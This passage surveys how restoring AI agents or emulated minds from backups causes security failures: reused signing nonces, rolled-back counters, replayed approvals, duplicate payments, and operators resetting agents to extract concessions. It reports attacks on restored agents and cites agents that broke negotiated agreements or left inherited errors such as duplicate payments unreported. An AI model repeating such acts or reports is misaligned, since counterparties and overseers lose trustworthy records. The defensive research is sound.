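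The attack on web servers was worse, because it revealed the server's private signing key. The server program, Apache, refreshed its random numbers before each connection, but by default it added little more than the time, which ran from the same starting point after each restore. An attacker only had to connect to two restores of one snapshot at the same second on the server's own clock. Ristenpart and Yilek wrote a script that tried to connect every tenth of a second. For each set-up they restored the server five times, which gave ten pairs of restores to compare. The table shows how many pairs gave away the key:

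| Virtual machine software | Host computer left running | Host restarted before each trial |
|---|---|---|
| VMware, clock not corrected | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| VMware, clock corrected after a restore | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| VirtualBox, clock corrected after a restore | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Correcting the clock often failed to help because the server started answering requests first.

### How two signatures reveal a private key

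Apache was using a signature scheme called DSA. Schnorr signatures have the same weakness, and the algebra is simpler. The signer has a private key x, and everyone knows a large prime number q. All the sums below are "mod q", meaning that only the remainder after dividing by q counts. To sign a message, the signer:

1. picks a random number k and computes from it a public value R, from which nobody can feasibly work out k;
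2. hashes R together with the message to get a number e;
3. computes s = k + e·x mod q, and publishes R and s.

Anyone who has the message can calculate e. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and x, so a single signature doesn't reveal either of them.

Now suppose the signer uses the same k for a second message. An observer will notice, because R is the same in both signatures. The messages differ, so the values of e differ as well:

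s₁ = k + e₁·x mod q

s₂ = k + e₂·x mod q

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes k:

s₁ − s₂ = (e₁ − e₂)·x mod q

x = (s₁ − s₂) / (e₁ − e₂) mod q

In a toy example, q = 11, x = 3 and k = 5. If e₁ = 2, then s₁ = 5 + 2 × 3 = 11, which is 0 mod 11. If e₂ = 7, then s₂ = 5 + 7 × 3 = 26, which is 4 mod 11. The observer calculates s₁ − s₂ = −4, which is 7 mod 11, and e₁ − e₂ = −5, which is 6 mod 11. Dividing by 6 mod 11 means multiplying by 2, because 6 × 2 = 12, which is 1 mod 11. The private key x is therefore 7 × 2 = 14 mod 11, which is 3. The calculation still takes a tiny fraction of a second with numbers of realistic size.

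If the restored copy signs the same message as the original, the two signatures are identical and the observer learns nothing. The danger comes when the copy signs a different message. Suppose the purchasing agent signed an order for paper on Tuesday morning, before replacing its key. On Thursday the copy restored from Monday's backup signs an order for chairs with the same k. A supplier who receives both orders can calculate the agent's old private key and forge orders to anyone who still accepts that key.

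### Keeping random numbers fresh

A program could ask the operating system for new random numbers just before each signature, but the snapshot also includes the operating system's generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found cases in which Linux produced the same sequence of random numbers every time it resumed from a given snapshot, and proposed a replacement for the Linux generator.

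Many virtual machines now have a "generation identifier", a number that the host computer changes when it starts a machine from a snapshot. Since 2022, Linux has been able to refresh its random number generator when this number changes. But not every host supplies the identifier, and a program that keeps its own private pool of random numbers may not detect the change. These details matter for any service that starts many AI agents from one snapshot with their programs still running.

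Ristenpart and Yilek proposed a second line of defence called hedging. Before signing, the software hashes the random number together with the private key and the message, and uses the result as k. Different messages then get different values of k even if the generator repeats a number. Ristenpart and Yilek showed that a sound signature scheme hedged in this way remains unforgeable even if an attacker chooses the random numbers, provided the hash function behaves ideally. Some newer schemes, such as Ed25519, calculate k from secret key material and the message, without a new random number.

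Hedging does little for a program creating a new long-term key, because the program usually has nothing except the random number to hash. If two forks of an agent each generate a new signing key to keep their work separate, they could end up with the same one.

### Keys that work only once

Some signature schemes are unsafe after a rollback even with a perfect random number generator. *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards agency NIST, sets out the rules for two such schemes. The security of these two schemes depends only on hash functions, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers, so the schemes suit devices that will need secure software updates for decades.

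The basic component is a chain of hashes. To sign a digit from 0 to 3, the signer picks a secret number and publishes the result of hashing it three times. If the digit is 1, she reveals the secret hashed once. Anyone can hash that twice more and check that the result matches the published value. But anyone can also hash it once more, which turns a signature on 1 into a signature on 2. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum, which gets smaller whenever a digit gets larger. A forger who raised a digit would have to lower the checksum, which would require running a hash backwards.

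The checksum prevents forgery only if the signer uses the key for just one message. Suppose she signs the two-digit message 13. Each digit adds its distance from 3 to the checksum, so the total is 2 + 0 = 2, and nobody can turn this signature into one for a different message. If she then signs 31 with the same key, the checksum is 0 + 2 = 2. A forger can take the first digit's value from the first signature and the second digit's value from the second, hash each once more, and get a valid signature on 22, whose checksum is also 2.

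A complete private key in these schemes is a large set of one-time keys, with a counter that records how many the signer has used. An ordinary backup includes the counter. If the counter is at 40 when the operator makes the backup, and the agent signs ten more messages before it fails, the restored copy will reuse those ten keys.

Cooper and colleagues therefore require special hardware that never exports the private key, even in encrypted form. The hardware must advance the counter and save it to permanent storage before releasing each signature. Writing the counter to a file may not be enough, because many operating systems delay the write, and a power cut during that delay would set the counter back.

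These rules prevent rollback by forbidding ordinary backups. Companies that had to keep a key for twenty years found this hard to accept. In *Update on SP 800-208*, Moody (2024) announced that NIST would revise the standard to let owners export their keys, with safeguards. According to a conference listing, ICMC's *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026), NIST was still working on the revision in April 2026.

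The replies to Moody show why this is difficult. Sebastien Riou, of the security company PQShield, suggested separating the secret numbers from the counter, so that owners could back up the secrets like any other key and protect the counter, which isn't secret, in some other way. Simo Sorce, of Red Hat, objected that this would make it easier to combine the secrets with an out-of-date counter. He also asked why anyone should bother, since NIST had by then approved SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that has no counter and is safe to restore from a backup. Another participant answered that the US government's rules for national security systems did not allow SLH-DSA. For an agent that expects to be restored often, SLH-DSA seems the better choice.

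*Hash-based Signatures* (Wiggers, 2026), guidance that the internet standards body IETF approved in March 2026, describes a safer way to back up these keys. The owner's hardware generates spare batches of one-time keys, exports the secret used to make each batch, and deletes its own copy. If all the signing devices fail, the owner loads one spare secret into a new device and erases it from the backup. Nobody has signed anything with that batch, so the new device cannot repeat an earlier use. Another option is to assign each batch to a period of time. After a failure, the owner waits for the next period, whose keys are unused as long as the clock never runs backwards. During the IETF's review, Deb Cooley suggested the simpler method of keeping the secret in backup hardware and updating a paper record of the counter before releasing each signature.

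### When a replaced key comes back

Old backups cause trouble for ordinary keys too. The purchasing agent replaced its signing key on Tuesday, and restoring Monday's backup brings the old one back. If the agent changed its key as a routine precaution, the result may be only a batch of rejected orders. If it changed the key because someone had stolen it, the restored copy and the thief now hold the same key. Suppliers who have heard about the change will reject orders from both, while the rest will accept them. The restored copy also doesn't remember the theft, so it has no reason to warn anyone.

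The backup also contains the agent's list of other people's keys. If a partner withdrew a stolen key after the backup was made, the restored copy will still trust messages signed with it. Restoring the backup also brings back deleted keys. People sometimes destroy a decryption key so that nobody can ever read certain old messages, but this doesn't work if a copy survives in a backup.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by issuing new keys instead of restoring old ones. *Identity Recovery* (More, 2023) describes both methods for phones and other devices. In a full restore, the replacement device takes over the old device's keys. In re-issuing, the replacement generates new keys, and an administrator checks that it is entitled to the old role before giving it new credentials. Re-issuing is the only option when the old keys were locked into hardware that has since broken.

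Re-issuing an agent's signing key is usually better than restoring it from a backup, because other people can learn the new public key and stop accepting the old one. Re-issuing doesn't work for a decryption key, since a new key cannot open files encrypted for the old one. A sensible backup policy therefore leaves out signing keys but keeps decryption keys for as long as anyone needs the files. Suppliers still have to find out that the old signing key is no longer valid, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it is often hard to withdraw a key both promptly and reliably.

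### Who holds the key to a stored mind

Anyone who stores a mind would presumably encrypt it, so that a thief who copied the file could not run it. The mind's survival then depends on the key. Keeping the only copy in the mind's own memory would not work, because someone would have to restore the mind before it could supply the key.

People already lock themselves out of their digital lives in a similar way. APNIC's *“For Want of a Nail” is strong in your login* (2022) discusses a thought experiment by Terence Eden, who imagined a fire that destroyed his computer, phone, tablet and USB sticks. His backup methods all depended on things he kept at home. The post suggests giving a copy to a trusted friend or putting one in a fireproof safe at work. But each extra copy is another that someone could steal.

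Secret sharing reduces both risks. The owner splits the key into shares and gives one to each of several holders. A chosen number of shares is enough to rebuild the key, but any fewer reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In the simplest version, where any two holders are enough, the owner draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the secret number. If the secret is 3 and the line rises by 4 at each step, the first holder gets the height at step 1, which is 7, and the second gets the height at step 2, which is 11. Together they can work out that the line rises by 4 and trace it back to 3. Either holder alone has only one point, and lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that a single share rules out no possible secret. To require three holders, the owner uses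 a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

Suppose there are five holders, each with a 10% chance of losing their share and a separate 10% chance of having it stolen. If three shares are needed, the owner can recover the key as long as no more than two are lost:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 10 × 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.991

So recovery succeeds 99.1% of the time. A thief needs at least three shares, and the chance of that is 0.9%. Other thresholds trade one risk for the other:

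| Shares needed, out of five | Owner can recover the key | Thieves can rebuild the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

These figures assume that losses are independent. If the five holders all live in one city, and there is a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys every share, the chance of recovery with three shares falls to about 94%. Holders may also conspire, which is hard to model as a separate 10% chance for each holder.

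Time is a bigger problem for a preserved brain or an emulation that may wait a century. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing their share in every decade, only about 35% of shares survive for a hundred years, and the chance that at least three of the five survive is about 23%. If the surviving holders meet every ten years and replace any lost shares, the chance rises to about 92%. They can also issue a new set of shares at each meeting, so that an old stolen share is useless with the new ones.

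Secret sharing protects the key only while it is in pieces. When the holders combine their shares, the computer that rebuilds the key can read it and could keep a copy. The computer that runs the mind must also be able to decrypt it. More describes a partial safeguard for ordinary keys, in which the old device encrypts them so that only a particular approved device can decrypt them. A stored mind could be protected the same way, but after fifty years there might be no working approved device left.

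### Stolen minds

Someone who steals a stored mind takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the victim may never find out. If she does, she can replace her passwords as she would a stolen key, but not her memories, and the thief's copy will still know everything she knew on the day of the backup.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the dangers of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Running a mind takes computing power as well as a file. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers from intruders, but expect it to be more destabilising for world politics if computing time is easy to steal. They also argue that publishing research methods makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but may make it more dangerous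 if they can't. They tentatively favour open research because they see some reasons to think good security is possible.

The economist Robin Hanson, who imagined an economy of emulated workers in *The Age of Em* (2016), also considered the theft of minds. A stolen copy of an excellent engineer would already be fully trained, and the thief could run a thousand of her without paying any of them. If emulations are conscious, this would be kidnapping and forced labour on a scale no criminal could manage today. Encrypting the original afterwards would not help the copies already stolen.

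A thief might want a mind's secrets rather than its labour. A human prisoner remembers the questions her interrogators have already asked. The holder of a stolen backup could ask a question, note how the copy reacted, then restore the backup and try a different approach on a copy with no memory of the first. After enough attempts, even a very discreet person might give something away. The same can be done to an AI agent, and a full snapshot of one may also contain working passwords that the thief can use without questioning it. A careful operator would keep those passwords outside the snapshot, in a separate service that supplies them only to an approved running copy, and would cancel them as soon as a backup went missing.

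## When the restored agent is out of date and the world is not

An old backup can cause trouble even if nobody steals it. The purchasing agent's own operator restored it in good faith from a complete backup, and every hash matched, but the agent was ready to pay a bill it had already paid. It lacked what Wu and colleagues call execution continuity. A restored agent has this property if everything its security depends on could have existed together in one valid, uninterrupted history.

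They give the example of a coding agent that has to remove malware from a program before its release. The agent deletes the malicious code, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. Someone then restores the files from before the clean-up but leaves the record in place. The record is genuine, but it refers to the cleaned files, so the agent may now release the malware as verified.

### States that never existed together

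In Wu and colleagues' model of a rollback, only the parts of an agent that the checkpoint covers return to their saved states. Let K be the set of those parts. If someone restores the checkpoint at time t, the agent resumes from the combination

X = (s for the parts in K, ρ for the parts outside K, Wₜ)

Here s is the saved state of each part, ρ is the state of any unsaved part, which may be newer or older than the checkpoint, and Wₜ is the state of the outside world at the time of the restore. These three states may never have existed at the same time.

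Monday's backup of the purchasing agent was complete, so K contains every part of the agent and there is no ρ. The restored agent is X = (every part on Monday, the world on Thursday). An agent that had run without interruption until Thursday would know about Tuesday's payment, but the restored agent does not. A bigger backup cannot fix this, because no backup of the agent includes the bank.

Suppose instead that the agent's budget tracker ran on another computer, which the backup did not cover. The combination would be X = (memory on Monday, tracker on Wednesday, the world on Thursday). The agent would see money deducted from its budget for a bill it believed it hadn't paid. That might confuse it, but it would also be a clue that something had happened since Monday.

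### Five ways a faithful restore can fail

Wu and colleagues describe five failures, none of which requires a damaged checkpoint or faulty restore software.

A checkpoint may leave out something the agent needs. Suppose an agent checks a settings file and writes the note "validated", and the checkpoint saves the note but not the file. After a crash, the system rebuilds the file from its original template, and the agent, relying on the note, installs settings that nobody has checked.

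A checkpoint may also contain all the necessary parts but record them at different times. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, tests the fix and notes that the tests passed. If the conversation was saved after the tests but the files were saved before the fix, the restored agent may submit the faulty version without testing it again.

Sometimes the saved parts agree with each other but the outside world has changed. For example, an agent saves a list of employees who should receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company after the backup, and the restored agent keeps sending that person documents.

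The agent may also do something different the second time. Suppose it runs a random selection of a program's tests and one of them finds a defect, but the agent crashes before recording the result. After the restore, it draws a different selection that misses the defect, and the program passes. Anyone who can restore the agent repeatedly can keep doing so until the program passes.

Finally, the agent may forget something it did to the outside world. For example, it might request a new password from a cloud service and crash before recording it. After the restore, it requests another and keeps track of only that one, so the first password stays active with nobody managing it. If the forgotten act was a payment, the agent may pay twice.

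The purchasing agent's complete backup protects it from missing parts, and from mismatched ones if the operator saved everything at the same moment. The other three failures can still happen. The agent's partner has turned out to be dishonest, and the agent has forgotten a payment. If it compares suppliers again, it might choose a different one and pay that supplier under an approval meant for the first.

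### How often restores fail

Of the 12 systems they examined, Wu and colleagues tested five, which between them make all three kinds of checkpoint. The tests used 347 task traces from two benchmarks, mostly of work in a computer terminal, and ran each task on all five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they picked one checkpoint at random, restored it and looked for the five failures. The table gives the share of runs with each failure, calculated from their counts:

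| Failure | Agent software's records (LangGraph, CrewAI) | Project files (Hermes, Cline) | Whole simulated computer (E2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed part is missing | 90% | 78% | 0% |
| Saved parts disagree | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| The outside world has changed | 14% | 6% | 16% |
| The second attempt differs | 73% | 71% | 50% |
| The agent forgets an outside act | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

Saving the whole computer eliminated the two failures that concern the agent's internal state, but not the others. Forgotten acts were rare mainly because few of the tasks made lasting changes to an outside service, so they could be much more common for an agent that spends money all day.

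Wu and colleagues counted a difference as security-relevant if it could make a task fail or end differently, so the high figures do not mean that most restores are open to attack. They tried to exploit a sample of 30 failures and succeeded every time, but they assumed that the attacker had written some of the instructions the agent was following. The table is not a fair ranking of the systems, because they take checkpoints at different times. CrewAI, for instance, never showed a mismatch with the outside world because its checkpoints came before the agent had looked at anything outside.

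Vague wording made some mismatches more likely. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the agents' records whose meaning depended on circumstances, including 222 uses of "now". A note written on Monday that a price quotation is "valid now" may be false by Thursday. Writing the date and the price in the note would avoid this problem.

They also built three complete attacks. With Hermes, a program containing malware was released as verified. With Cline, an email-forwarding rule that the user had approved only for a disposable test mailbox ended up on a real one. With LangGraph, one approval produced two payments. The attackers did not alter any checkpoint.

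### Repeated payments and reused approvals

Banks and shops have a defence against accidental repeats. Each request carries a unique reference number, and the bank or shop ignores a second request with the same number. This works for ordinary programs because they can send the same request again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, point out that a language model writes its request afresh each time. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number, sends the money and then crashes. After the restore it makes up a different number, so the bank treats the request as new and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

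They tested this with a simulated bank and the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the ten without a restore did. Because the samples are small, the true rate could be as low as about 70% with a restore and as high as about 30% without one. The difference is still large enough to show that the restore caused the duplicates in this set-up. It is less certain how often a restore would do so with other models or instructions.

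Larger tests of retries in general suggest that duplicates are common, though they don't measure how often restoring a backup causes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites the LIMBO benchmark, in which leading models repeated an action that was still in progress, or whose request had arrived twice, in 56–74% of trials. Attaching a fixed reference number to every such request cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The paper also cites UndoBench, in which agents that simply tried again after losing a confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

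A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In an example from *ACRFence*, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a token (data that proves it has permission) that should work only once. After the deletion, an employee restores the agent to a point before it used the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. If the server checks only that the token is genuine, it will accept the token again. In the paper's test, this happened in both trials. When the server kept a list of revoked tokens, it rejected every attempt.

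Two trials are far too few to estimate a rate, but an estimate is hardly needed here, because a server that checks only whether a token is genuine should accept a genuine one every time. In a similar case outside the laboratory, a user of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, reported that a single-use token had reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot, and that it could not be revoked.

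### Keeping a record outside the backup

The most direct remedy is a log of irreversible acts that isn't rolled back when the agent is restored. If the purchasing agent's operator had kept one, the restored agent could have found Tuesday's payment in it. Zheng and colleagues propose having a second language model compare each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the software returns the earlier result without acting again. If it differs in an important detail, such as the recipient, the software blocks it until someone declares that the agent is starting a new branch of work.

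This system had not been built or tested when the paper was written, and the second model could make mistakes. For example, a company may want two identical orders of paper, and a model comparing them could wrongly block the second order.

The timing of the log entry is also a problem, because the agent can crash between paying and writing the entry. If it pays first, the crash leaves a payment with no record, and if it writes the entry first, the crash leaves a record of a payment that never happened. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 tasks and deliberately caused a failure between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 tasks, and recording first in 93. Because the failures were deliberate, these figures don't measure how often an agent would crash at that moment, but they do show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem.

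A log can handle this gap if it distinguishes "about to pay" from "paid". When a restored agent finds only the first entry, it can ask the bank whether a payment with that reference number went through, provided the bank can answer. Wang and colleagues stress that getting no reply is not evidence that the payment failed, since it may have succeeded and only the confirmation got lost. They compare several recent recovery systems and find that all of them still depend on outside services in some way. One system holds back outgoing actions until it has checked the whole plan, and another records how to reverse each action. But a refund can fail, and some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a letter that someone has already read.

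An approval is safer if it names exactly one act. "Pay invoice 118, £400, once" is much harder to reuse than "payment approved". In the paper about the school's laptop, Zheng and colleagues prove that even a record of every call and every approval can be insufficient. Suppose a restored agent asks to "approve purchase 42". The software has to determine whether this is the same purchase as before, which can reuse the old approval, or a new one, and the wording of the request doesn't show which. The record therefore has to link each call to the act it refers to. Given such a record, their method finds every safe way to continue, or proves that there is none. The method works only if every action passes through the trusted software and someone has written down all the relevant rules.

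*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes the checking further by requiring the agent to supply, before each action, a proof that the action keeps to its contract. A small separate program checks the proof. In the paper's travel example, the agent may commit to spending at most 2,000 in total, may book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and may share personal details only with the consulate. If restoring the agent leaves the checker's records up to date, a hotel booking the agent has forgotten will still count against its budget.

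Whoever accepts an approval is in the best position to cancel it. A supplier or server that keeps its own list of used approvals can reject a reused one without knowing that the agent was restored from an earlier backup. But the list must not share a backup with the agent, and the Vault report suggests what can happen if the list itself is restored to an earlier state. The remedy also depends on other companies, some of which check only whether an approval is genuine, not whether it has been used.

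A counter can show that an agent has been rolled back. Someone other than the agent keeps the counter, which can only go up. The agent raises it before each important act and saves a copy of the latest value. If Monday's backup contains 212 and the outside counter stands at 219, the restored agent knows that it has forgotten up to seven acts, but it needs a log to find out what they were. It also can't tell from the counter whether the rollback was an honest repair or an attack, because both leave it with an old number.

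An agent that is restored and told nothing may also repeat its original mistake. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace where each error began. The model judged that going back to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, it traced the error to a plan or policy that the agent would probably have followed again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent and its surroundings together but lets the agent keep information from the abandoned attempt. This is useful as long as the agent can tell which notes describe work that no longer exists. Otherwise, the notes could create the kind of mismatch that Wu and colleagues warn about.

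### When the other side remembers

The people an agent deals with keep their memories when the agent is restored. On Thursday, the purchasing agent's dishonest partner remembers being caught but the agent does not, so the partner can try again and avoid whatever gave it away the first time.

A restored agent may also fail to recognise an honest supplier's claim. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent promised to buy fifty chairs in return for a discount. When the supplier asks for the order on Friday, the restored agent has no memory of the promise. A dishonest supplier could claim a promise that was never made, and the agent couldn't tell the two cases apart by searching its memory. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments have to remain traceable to whatever authorised them, even though the commitments aren't part of its memory. For the chairs, the operator could separately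 store a copy of the agreement signed by both sides.

A person who can restore the agent at will has a much greater advantage. Suppose each fresh negotiation has an independent 1% chance of ending in a concession the agent should not make. The chance of at least one concession after n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 300. The agent might still correctly believe in each conversation that it is very unlikely to give in during that conversation.

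This calculation assumes that the person learns nothing from one attempt to the next, but each refusal may reveal something. Suppose an agent is selling a used machine and will accept any offer at or above a secret minimum, which could be any of 512 prices. A buyer offers the middle price, sees whether the agent accepts, resets it before the deal becomes final, and repeats this with the prices that remain. Each answer halves the number of possible prices, so nine attempts are enough to find the minimum (2⁹ = 512), which the buyer then offers. A human seller would remember the earlier offers and become suspicious long before the ninth.

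*From Player to Master* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that remembering an opponent helps. Over five games of rock-paper-scissors, a model without memory of earlier games scored 0.43, while one with a trained memory scored 3.28. In a poker game, the scores were −1.36 and 2.03. Nobody reset the players in these experiments, and some of the difference may come from the training rather than from remembering.

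### Fixed policies, promises and deals

*The Artificial Self* argues that the mere possibility of being reset should change how an AI bargains. A person who suspects a trick can refuse, play along to learn more, or say what she suspects. If an AI does any of these, the person it is talking to can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and use what they learned on a version of the AI that has no memory of what followed. The paper compares this to arguing with someone who can see into the future. It recommends that such an AI reveal less in each conversation and rely more on fixed policies than on justifying each decision separately.

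A firm rule might help because attempts to persuade the agent can be repeated. An agent that decides each case on its merits may be persuaded 1% of the time. If a firm rule reduces that to 0.01%, the chance of at least one concession in 300 attempts falls from 95% to 3%. The seller could also fix a price of £700 and refuse to bargain. The buyer would then learn only the price, however often he reset the seller.

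An agent that could be reset is, in effect, choosing for every version of itself that might face the same request. A small risk may be reasonable to take once but not 300 times. The agent's rule for handling the request also has to cover the different ways a person might phrase it, because someone with unlimited attempts may find a single loophole and can then use it every time.

Fixed policies also disadvantage honest people. The seller with a fixed price loses a customer who would have paid £650, even if the seller would gladly have accepted that. An agent that explains less is more frustrating, and it may refuse a reasonable exception because it can't tell who is asking for the first time. *The Artificial Self* notes that most companies offering leading AI models let users go back in a conversation, but that a company using AI for customer service is unlikely to. Limiting each person to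 ten attempts would also help, reducing the 95% chance to just under 10%, provided the person couldn't open more accounts.

Promises are harder to replace with a policy, because a promise normally depends on the person who made it remembering it and facing consequences for breaking it. *The Artificial Self* raises the questions of what an AI's promise means if nobody can hold the AI accountable, and what the AI could do if the other side had misled it. After a restore, the AI that has to keep a promise may also have no memory of making it. The purchasing agent's operator could adopt a rule that the company honours every promise in the signed record and no others. A supplier would then rely on the company and its records instead of the agent's memory.

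Agents can break agreements without any restore. In a bargaining game from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), one agent proposed taking two units of stone and eight of wood, and the other accepted. In its final choice, the first agent claimed all ten units of wood without mentioning the agreement in its reasoning, and both agents scored zero. In another game, an agent openly went back on its own proposal. These are only two examples, but they suggest that a written agreement helps only if something makes the agent consult it.

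*The Artificial Self* suggests that an AI could bargain less cautiously if it had strong evidence that nobody would roll it back. A counter kept by someone both sides trust might supply part of that evidence by showing the agent whether it had already been reset, though it could not rule out a later reset. A number in the conversation would not be enough, because whoever controls what the agent reads could change it.

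An operator could instead give up the ability to reset the agent. The agent's promises would be easier to rely on, but the operator would lose the usual way of recovering from a crash or a mistake. *The Artificial Self* raises a similar objection to treating AIs as single, continuous individuals. People would have to give up much of their ability to put a model in simulated situations and monitor its internal states, which many plans for keeping AI safe depend on.

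## How a restored mind could be checked

An operator who can restore an agent needs a way to tell whether a restore has worked. The easiest checks compare files, but they reveal the least about the mind. Better checks compare what the restored copy knows and does with what the original knew and did, or examine how the copy works inside.

### Checking the file and its surroundings

A matching hash is good evidence that a backup is unchanged only if the operator stores the hash separately from the backup, because an attacker who can replace both can make them match. Even then, the hash covers only the bytes that somebody saved. A backup that left out the agent's list of suppliers would pass, and so would a faithful backup of an agent that a fraudster had already deceived. An operator that rents its model from another company usually can't hash the weights, because it doesn't have the file.

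Technicians could hash the scan data from a brain as soon as the microscope produced it. Checking the hash later would show whether the data had changed in storage, but not whether the scan had matched the tissue.

*SecondChance* also checks the restored state of the simulated phone accounts, bank records and apps that the agent works with. A checkpoint enters the benchmark only if replaying the recorded actions reproduces it exactly. This is possible because the test simulates everything the agent interacts with, whereas an operator can't restore a real bank's records.

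Each of the benchmark's 129 checkpoints also contains a mistake that an agent made in an earlier attempt at the task, so a perfect restore brings the mistake back. The agent may, for example, have switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a message that the change had succeeded. Twelve models continued from these checkpoints. The best, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with repair instructions, although some of the mistakes were impossible to fix.

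An agent can also finish its task without repairing the damage. In the tests with simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original mistake in place, including some that left a duplicate payment.

### What the copy says about itself

Asking a restored copy whether it is the original is almost useless, because a perfect copy and one whose loyalties had shifted slightly would both sincerely say yes. Suppose 99% of good copies and 98% of subtly altered ones say yes. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should raise her confidence that the copy is good from 50% to only 50.3% after hearing yes.

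An operator also cannot count on an agent to report a fault. In the phone and banking tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the inherited mistake in 74% of the runs where it had no repair instructions. None of the other models did so in more than 6% of runs, even when the researchers told them that there was a mistake or where it was.

A poor self-description can also be a false alarm. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) present PAI-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent knows and acts on the identity its operator has given it. They installed each of 16 invented identities on three models, making 48 agents. They asked each agent for particular facts about itself and, separately, for a four-sentence description of who it was, where it came from, what it was for and how it addressed the person it worked with.

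| Detail | Correct when asked directly | Present in the self-description |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own name | 48 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
| The name of the agent it descended from | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| How it addresses its human partner | 48 of 48 | 42 of 48 |

In 39 of the 48 descriptions, the agent named its software package. In a follow-up with eight identities, asking explicitly for each detail raised the number of descriptions with all three from none to seven. An operator who relied on the open question would have wrongly concluded that most of these agents had forgotten where they came from.

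A shared secret could expose an impostor who had never had access to the backup. Before the backup, the original could memorise a phrase that nobody else knows, and the restored copy could repeat it. But copying a mind copies its secrets, so both members of a fork would pass, and so would a copy held by a thief. A signature made with the agent's private key has the same weakness. A secret created after the backup can help show how old the backup is. If the purchasing agent can't produce Tuesday's new key, it probably comes from a backup made before Tuesday, but it may still be an honest and accurate copy.

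### Questions that depend on the right history

An interviewer can make impersonation harder by asking about events that the impostor's sources don't cover. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two hypothetical versions of a 30-year-old software engineer called Mara. Both come from Montana and have the same education, hobbies and personality. One spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia. The other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. An AI that knows only what they have in common can sound like either one.

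One way to check a restored mind is to ask about things the original never experienced. For example, an interviewer asks Mara, who is from Seattle, where she found the best matcha when she lived in Japan. A language model can easily invent a tea shop, but Mara should answer that she never lived there, which He and Yu call "appropriate ignorance". A copy that answers every question well may be drawing on its model's general knowledge instead of the life it is supposed to have lived.

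Imitation also has a proven limit. An imitator that has only the shared profile will answer the same way whichever Mara it is supposed to be. If no answer to a question suits both women, it can be right about at most one of them, so its average score over the two lives is at most 1/2. With m possible lives, the limit is 1/m. This limit applies only to the average, so an imitator that guesses it should be the Mara from Kyoto, and sticks to the guess, could get every question right if that is the correct life. Asking more questions about the same two lives wouldn't catch it, but adding more possible lives would reduce its chance of guessing correctly.

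He and Yu designed a full test with 50 invented lives and about 10,000 questions, and have reported a pilot with two pairs of lives. Models that saw only the shared profile scored 0% at telling the lives apart, and systems with access to the recorded history scored 87.5% to 100%.

Checkers can also compare what the copy knows with the date of its backup. A copy restored from Monday's backup shouldn't know about a payment made on Tuesday unless somebody has told it. If it knows without having been told, the operator may have started the wrong backup, or later information may have leaked into the copy.

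Good questions for a restored person would be about things that her friends remember but no one wrote down, because someone who built an imitation from her diary could prepare it for any question the diary answers. But friends misremember and people forget, so a wrong answer would be weak evidence against the copy. He and Yu avoid this problem by inventing complete histories, which real people don't have. If a history lists every pet Mara had in 2021, a claim that she had another one that year is false.

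### Measuring fidelity with a battery of tests

A restored mind could remember the right life and still differ from the original in other ways. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose measuring the fidelity of a brain emulation with a large set of tests. Some would examine the activity of the simulated neurons, and others the emulated person's skills in many areas. Fidelity would mean how closely the results match those of the original person, or those of typical human brains if the original's results aren't available.

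Linssen and Koene want the tests mainly to guide design. An emulation calculates the brain's state in small steps of time, and halving their length typically doubles the computing needed. Engineers also have to decide how precisely to store each number and how finely to divide each neuron. They can't tell from the design alone which of these refinements would make the copy more like the person. The tests could show, for example, whether smaller time steps improved the copy's memory. They might also reveal flaws in the reconstruction, since amnesia could be a sign that it had missed some synapses.

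Combining the results into one score is difficult. If one copy of a woman remembers more of her childhood and another has quicker reactions, which copy is better depends on what she cares about. Linssen and Koene expect people to make different choices and worry that only the rich will be able to afford the best emulations. They recommend legal and ethical standards with a minimum set of tests that every emulation would have to take.

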